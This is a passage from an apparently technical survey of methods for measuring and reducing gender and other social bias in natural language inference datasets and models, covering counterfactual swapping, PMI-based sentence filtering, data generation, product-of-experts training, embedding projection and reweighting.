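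Swapped copies also remove links between pairs and labels. In the earlier dataset, 200 of 250 woman–nurse rows were entailments, but only 50 of 250 man–nurse rows were. Swapping gives each pair 250 entailments and 250 neutral items. The other three repairs would remove these links only if the builder applied them to each label separately. Zhao and colleagues' experiment on WinoBias suggests that swapping also works on training data, since a swapped copy of the training corpus reduced the gender gap more than any other single change.

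The program has to swap every word that marks gender, including pronouns, or it will produce items like the one about the nanny, in which a leftover "she" changes the correct label. Swapping pairs is not enough when there are more than two groups. With 32 nationalities, the program has to rewrite each row for all 32, which makes the dataset 32 times as large.

### Choosing words by their associations in pretraining text

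These repairs balance the dataset's own counts but don't change the models' training text, where "nurse" may still appear far more often near "she" than near "he". *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) introduces UnStereoEval, a method that builds test sentences from words with little association with either pronoun in that text, then checks whether models still prefer one.

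Their word counts come from the Pile, a large public collection of text on which several language models trained. After removing very common words, they count how often each remaining word appears with "she" and with "he" in a ten-word window. The score for a word w is:

δ(w) = PMI(w, she) − PMI(w, he)

A positive score means that the word leans towards "she", and a negative score means that it leans towards "he". Writing out the two PMI terms shows that the probability of w itself cancels:

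δ(w) = log [P(w, she) / P(w, he)] − log [P(she) / P(he)]

δ compares the balance of pronouns near the word with the balance in the whole corpus. The word's own frequency cancels, so a rare word doesn't automatically get an extreme score, although its score is still noisy.

Belem and colleagues score each sentence by its most gendered word, the one whose δ has the largest absolute value. They call this score MaxPMI and keep a sentence only if the score's absolute value is at most a threshold η. A sentence whose words score 0.1, −0.2 and 0.9 fails at η = 0.65, although their average is only 0.27. They don't state the base of the logarithm in δ, so a threshold of 0.65 could let a word lean towards one pronoun by a factor of up to 1.6 in base 2, 1.9 with natural logarithms, or 4.5 in base 10.

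The score also exists only for words that occur with both pronouns, about 55,500 words or 46 percent of the cleaned English vocabulary. A word that occurs only near "she" gets no score, though it may be more gendered than any word that has one. Spanish text in the corpus may inflate the counts for "he", which is also a Spanish verb form. The rankings also depend on which pair of gendered words is used. When Belem and colleagues replaced "she" and "he" with "aunt" and "uncle" or with "mummy" and "daddy", the resulting rankings tended to be in the opposite order to those from most other pairs.

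Existing bias tests contain many gendered words, so Belem and colleagues also generate new sentences:

1. **Choosing seed words.** They draw 500 words at random from those with δ between −0.263 and 0.263. Words near the female end of this range include "dormitory" and "baths", and words near the male end include "decision" and "intellects".
2. **Writing sentences.** They ask GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, for five sentences containing a seed word and "she", and five containing the seed word and "he". The prompt asks for sentences that are gender-neutral and avoid stereotypes. They repeat this for maximum lengths of 5, 10 and 20 words.
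3. **Making pairs.** A program swaps the pronoun to produce the other version. Where this is ambiguous, as with "her", which can become "him" or "his", the language model edits the sentence.
4. **Filtering.** The language model judges whether each sentence is likely or unlikely, and the program drops a pair if either version is unlikely. It then applies the MaxPMI threshold.

The filter for unlikely sentences depends on a language model, much as a perplexity cutoff does, but it removes both versions of a sentence together, which keeps the pronouns balanced. In a small check, six computer scientists judged an average of 97 percent of the sampled sentences neutral.

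The threshold removes far more from tests about occupations than from the generated sentences:

| Dataset | All pairs | Left at η = 0.8 | Left at η = 0.65 | Share left at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated sentences of up to five words | 4,404 | 3,978 | 3,701 | 84% |
| Winogender | 240 | 150 | 107 | 45% |
| WinoBias | 1,586 | 675 | 409 | 26% |

Belem and colleagues then compared the probabilities that 28 language models gave to the two versions of each sentence. They counted a model as neutral on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. In their summary, they report that models were neutral on only 9 to 41 percent of pairs, which fits the results for the shortest generated sentences. The printed results for the filtered versions of WinoBias and Winogender range from 2.8 to 43.9 percent.

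Stricter filtering hardly helped. On the shortest sentences, lowering the threshold to 0.65 changed no model's score by more than 1.33 points. Scores on Winogender changed more, by up to 11.84 points, but only 107 of its pairs remained. Belem and colleagues conclude that gender-related words in a sentence are not the only source of bias.

This conclusion is probably right, but even a model that exactly matched its training text might fail the test. A δ of zero means that the pronouns near a word have the same balance as in the whole corpus, which need not be even. Suppose "he" is twice as common as "she" overall. Then "he" is also twice as common near a word with δ = 0, and a model that had learned this ratio exactly would exceed the factor of 1.65. This could account for part of the strong male preference that all the models showed on WinoBias and Winogender. It can't account for the results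 on the shortest generated sentences, where the share of pairs leaning female exceeded the share leaning male by 57.5 points for MPT 30B, but the male share was 51.6 points higher for Mixtral.

UnStereoEval needs several changes to work on premise–hypothesis pairs. MaxPMI would have to cover every word in both sentences except the group word. For "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The man ate a bagel", the words to score are "accountant", "ate" and "bagel". Scores based on "woman" and "man" would match the hypotheses better than scores based on pronouns, but they exist for only about 30,000 words. For 32 nationalities there is no natural pair to subtract, so the builder might use the gap between a word's highest and lowest PMI across the groups. The rarer nationalities would leave many words without a score.

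The neutrality test would compare label probabilities rather than sentence probabilities. A model would pass if its probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction barely changed when "woman" replaced "man". The builder would also need to count associations in the NLI training data separately for each label, since pretraining text has no labels and can't show that woman–nurse pairs tend to be entailments.

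The filter itself would not damage a crossed design, because it ignores the group word and removes an occupation or activity for every group.

### Repairing the data that NLI models learn from

A model may learn stereotypes from training data such as SNLI, and these can affect its answers even on a perfectly balanced test. Researchers have tried several ways to clean such data, mostly to remove links between words and labels rather than social stereotypes.

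In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) generate new examples and reject those that strengthen a shortcut. They train GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a matching hypothesis. To make the labels more reliable, they also train it to give a hypothesis a low probability when the label is wrong, and they discard examples when a separate NLI model assigns low confidence to the label.

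Their filter uses the z statistic from *Competency Problems*. It builds the cleaned dataset in batches, and before each batch it finds the features most strongly linked to each label in the data accepted so far. It then rejects any new example that pairs one of those features with its linked label. The features are single words, two-word phrases, hypothesis length, word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model.

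With a generator trained on SNLI, this filter rejected about 85 percent of the new examples, because the generator had reproduced SNLI's shortcuts. Adding its output to SNLI unfiltered would have made the problem worse. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the generator further to avoid the features that the filter rejects. They tested the results with BERT on the ordinary SNLI test set and on SNLI-hard, the part of it that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong:

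| Training data | SNLI accuracy (%) | SNLI-hard accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| Original SNLI plus filtered new examples | 90.67 | 81.78 |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered new examples | 88.08 | 82.82 |

Filtering the original examples as well raised accuracy by about one point on the hard items and lowered it by about two and a half on the ordinary ones. Part of that loss may come from removing the shortcuts, since they also work on the ordinary test set. Larger models gained less, and ALBERT-xxlarge's accuracy on one hard test set didn't improve.

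The largest gain came on HANS, a test made of sentence pairs in which word overlap is misleading. When Wu and colleagues applied their method to MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI with more varied text, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 54.36 to 67.69 percent. Bias-NLI's sentence pairs also have very high overlap, so a model that relied less on overlap might answer "neutral" more often there even if it still associated nurses with women. Its higher score would then look like reduced bias.

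None of the filter's features would catch a correlation between the word pair woman–nurse and the entailment label. The two words are in different sentences, so they never form a two-word phrase, and swapping "woman" for "man" leaves the word overlap between the sentences unchanged. Wu and colleagues note that users can add their own features. For social bias, these should be the group–trait pairs.

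Román Jaimes targets specific phrases instead of repairing the whole dataset. The program finds the phrases most strongly linked to a label, such as "nobody is" with contradiction. It then takes examples containing those phrases and uses GPT-5 mini to change each premise just enough to change the label. The hypothesis stays the same. For example, "The boys are outside" turns from an entailment into a contradiction when the new premise puts the boys' trampoline inside. The program keeps a new example only if it passes checks by two language models. Each phrase then appears with two different labels, so it no longer reveals the label.

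Training only on these examples made the model worse at ordinary inference. Román Jaimes therefore mixed them with an equal number of random SNLI examples, drawn afresh for each pass through the data:

| Training | SNLI accuracy (%) | Both versions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Then rewritten pairs only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Then rewritten pairs mixed with SNLI | 88.4 | 81.0 |

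The last column counts an original example and its rewritten version as a success only if the model gets both right. A model that ignored the premise would score zero, because it would give the same answer to both. The gain of 17.5 points is large, but the test examples came from the same procedure as the training examples, so some of the gain may come from the model's familiarity with that style of rewriting.

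The method could backfire on a test like Bias-NLI. It turns neutral examples into entailments or contradictions and never creates new neutral ones. Only a sixth of the rewritten pairs are neutral, and after mixing with SNLI the share is a quarter instead of a third. The judges are also told to treat the premise as a complete description of the scene, so that any person it doesn't mention is absent. Given the premise "The accountant ate a bagel", a model that learned this assumption too broadly might answer "contradiction" to a hypothesis that mentions a woman, because the premise doesn't mention one. Román Jaimes didn't test for social bias, so both effects are only possibilities.

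A version for stereotypes could keep "The woman ate a bagel" as the hypothesis and vary how a nurse is described in the premise. The label is entailment if the nurse is described as a woman, and neutral if the nurse's gender is left open. The builder would then repeat this for engineers and for men.

### Changing the training method or the model

Product-of-experts training keeps the data but reduces what a model can gain from a known shortcut. It combines the main model with a deliberately biased one, such as a hypothesis-only classifier, by multiplying their probabilities for each label and rescaling them to sum to one. It then computes the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, from this combined prediction. After training, only the main model makes predictions.

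Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is sleeping", the correct label is contradiction, and the biased model gives that label a probability of 0.9. If the main model gives each label a probability of one third, the combined probability of contradiction is still 0.9. The loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone. This example therefore changes the main model little, and examples whose labels can't be predicted from the hypothesis alone have more influence.

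Wu and colleagues also tried this method. Using unaltered SNLI, it reached 90.25 percent accuracy on the ordinary test and 82.92 percent on SNLI-hard. This matches the best of their cleaned datasets on SNLI-hard, without their loss of accuracy on the ordinary test. Combining the two methods raised accuracy on SNLI-hard to 84.48 percent but lowered it to 87.65 percent on the ordinary test. They ran each of these combinations only once, so small differences mean little.

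*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports a similarly small loss of accuracy. Accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.30 to 89.10 percent, while the share of answers that agreed with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85 to 45.00 percent. Despite its title, the paper reweights training examples instead of multiplying the two models' predictions. Each example gets the weight 1/(c^λ + ε), where c is the hypothesis-only model's highest label probability, λ = 1.5, and ε is a small constant. The weight falls whenever the hypothesis-only model is confident. Unlike true product-of-experts training, this method therefore downweights the examples that model gets confidently wrong, which are the ones that best show the shortcut failing.

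The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 percent in some places and 45.80 percent in others. If it were 57.7 percent, this model and the reweighted model would both be right on at least 46.8 percent of the items, so they couldn't agree on only 45.00 percent. The model used in the comparison must therefore be the one with 45.80 percent accuracy. A perfect NLI model would agree with it 45.80 percent of the time, because they would agree whenever the hypothesis-only model was right. The reweighted model is already at about that level, so a further drop in agreement wouldn't be an improvement. But a hypothesis-only model with 45.80 percent accuracy has missed most of SNLI's shortcuts, since Román Jaimes reached 61.6 percent with the same small architecture. Low agreement with such a weak model is limited evidence that the shortcuts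 are gone.

Even a successful repair can redirect a model to another shortcut. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built small datasets with two planted cues. One was a single word linked to a label, and the other was a match between the two sentences. They then trained BERT with three methods, each aimed only at the word. In a task about synonyms and antonyms, the results were:

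| Method | Reliance on the word | Reliance on the match between sentences | Accuracy without either cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.902 | 0.750 | 67.6 |
| Reweighting | 0.486 | 0.999 | 67.1 |
| Product of experts | 0.495 | 1.000 | 70.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.418 | 0.825 | 66.6 |

A reliance of 0.5 means that the cue doesn't affect the answers. Reweighting and product of experts removed the reliance on the word, but the models then almost always followed the match between sentences and improved little at the task. Models trained with confidence regularization, which makes a model less certain on examples with the known cue, shifted less in this task.

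These datasets are artificial and their cues are very strong, but the result is still a reason for caution when cleaning NLI data with a hypothesis-only model. A link between "nurse" in the premise and "woman" in the hypothesis is also a cue that spans both sentences, so a model that can no longer use the hypothesis alone might rely on it more. Ravichander and colleagues didn't test whether this happens with group–trait pairs, and nobody else appears to have either.

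Dev and colleagues change the embeddings instead of the data. They subtract the embedding of "she" from that of "he" to get a gender direction, then replace each word's embedding v with v − (v·u)u, where u is the gender direction scaled to length one. This removes the part of v that lies along u. With GloVe, Fraction Neutral on the gender test rose from 0.394 to 0.519, though the model still got nearly half the pairs wrong. Removing random directions gave 0.405 on average, so the improvement is specific to the gender direction. The score rose from 0.760 to 0.887 for nationality and from 0.765 to 0.894 for religion.

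The method is more limited for models whose embeddings depend on context. Removing a direction from the full embeddings of ELMo or BERT didn't reduce the measured bias. It helped only in the first layer, where each word or word piece still has a fixed embedding, and only for gender. Projection can also remove information that a model needs, as *OSCaR* showed with an example where the model no longer inferred that a matriarch is a woman.

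### Balanced data and biased models

If models learned shortcuts only from uneven counts, evening out the counts should remove them. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* by reweighting four datasets. For every word that occurred at least 100 times, they looked for weights that would make all the labels equally common among the examples containing it. For SNLI, this meant balancing 3,866 words at once.

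The table shows the average gap between the label shares for a word or phrase and the shares in a balanced dataset, so zero would mean perfect balance. The gaps for phrases come from 200 randomly chosen two-word phrases per dataset. QNLI is an inference task about questions and answers, and QQP involves judging whether two questions are duplicates.

| Dataset | Gap for words, before → after | Gap for two-word phrases, before → after |
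|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 → 0.084 | Not reported |

Reweighting failed on MNLI, which had little imbalance to begin with. On the other three datasets, it reduced the imbalance in words but increased it in phrases.

To test the trained models, Serrano and colleagues took the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. For test examples containing such a word, they compared a model's accuracy when the example had the word's usual label with its accuracy when the example had another label. A model that doesn't use the link should do equally well in both cases. They then calculated how likely the observed difference would be if the model's errors were spread at random.

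For RoBERTa models trained on ordinary SNLI, that probability was at most about 2 × 10⁻²³. After reweighting it was still about 10⁻¹⁴, which is overwhelming evidence of bias. The models trained on QQP also stayed biased. For QNLI, the evidence was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterwards. Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because smaller networks trained only on the reweighted data, including those trained on QNLI, were biased too.

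Serrano and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model can still learn an association after reweighting. First, the model can pick it up from longer phrases whose labels reweighting has made more unbalanced. Second, larger weights don't add variety. If "nobody" occurs in thousands of contradictions and a dozen entailments, the model still trains on the same dozen entailments, however heavily they are weighted.

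The experiment is a limited test of balancing because reweighting removed only about 30 percent of the average imbalance in SNLI, and the models may have learned some of what was left. The results for QQP are stronger evidence because the imbalance fell by about 70 percent. The probabilities also indicate how certain it is that a bias exists, not how large it is, and Serrano and colleagues don't report the difference in accuracy.

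A template builder can generate 300 more woman–engineer rows with different activities instead of giving the existing 100 a weight of 2.5. The builder can also balance the labels of group–trait pairs directly. Someone who repairs SNLI one word at a time can't be sure that its pairs end up balanced, and the results for phrases suggest that such a repair could even strengthen a link between a pair and a label.

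### When a repair removes what the test is about

Schwartz and Stanovsky object to balancing even where it works, because they defend relying on default assumptions. When asked who the president of the United States is, people assume the question is about the present. They also assume that an elephant is taller than a zebra, although a story could contain a giant zebra. These defaults are correlations, so a model could no longer learn them from a dataset balanced to remove them.

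They make an exception for social bias, where the harm gives designers a reason to stop models from learning the default. Under this exception, a model can still represent the fact that most nurses in many countries are women, and answer "neutral" when a premise about a nurse doesn't mention gender. The error is to assume that a particular nurse is a woman because most nurses are. Corrected training data should therefore keep some examples that pair nurses with women, and teach the model to recognize when the text settles the question. Deleting every such example would leave the model with only the associations from pretraining.

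Pairs linked by definition, such as nun–woman, are an exception, because balancing their labels would mean adding wrong ones.

A test has to keep the stereotypical pair. If the builder deleted all 400 woman–nurse rows from the invented table, no remaining item could show whether a model infers that a nurse is a woman. The deletion would also create a new association, because "woman" would then appear only with "engineer". The four repairs at the start of this section avoid both problems by keeping every pair and changing how much each one counts.

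UnStereoEval's filter removes the pairs themselves. This suits its aim of testing whether models favor one pronoun when the other words in a sentence are only weakly associated with gender. If the filter were used to repair a test of occupational stereotypes, it would remove most of what the test is meant to measure along with the association. The 409 pairs left in WinoBias can show a general preference for "he", but little about stereotypes of particular occupations such as nursing.

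The filter is more useful for building a control group. Suppose a crossed test includes both strongly gendered occupations and neutral ones, with δ close to zero. If a model gives entailment a probability 0.30 higher for "woman" than for "man" when the premise mentions a nurse, and 0.05 higher when it mentions a neutral occupation, then about 0.25 of the difference depends on the occupation. The remaining 0.05 is a general preference for "woman", which a test containing only nurses would include in its measure of the stereotype.
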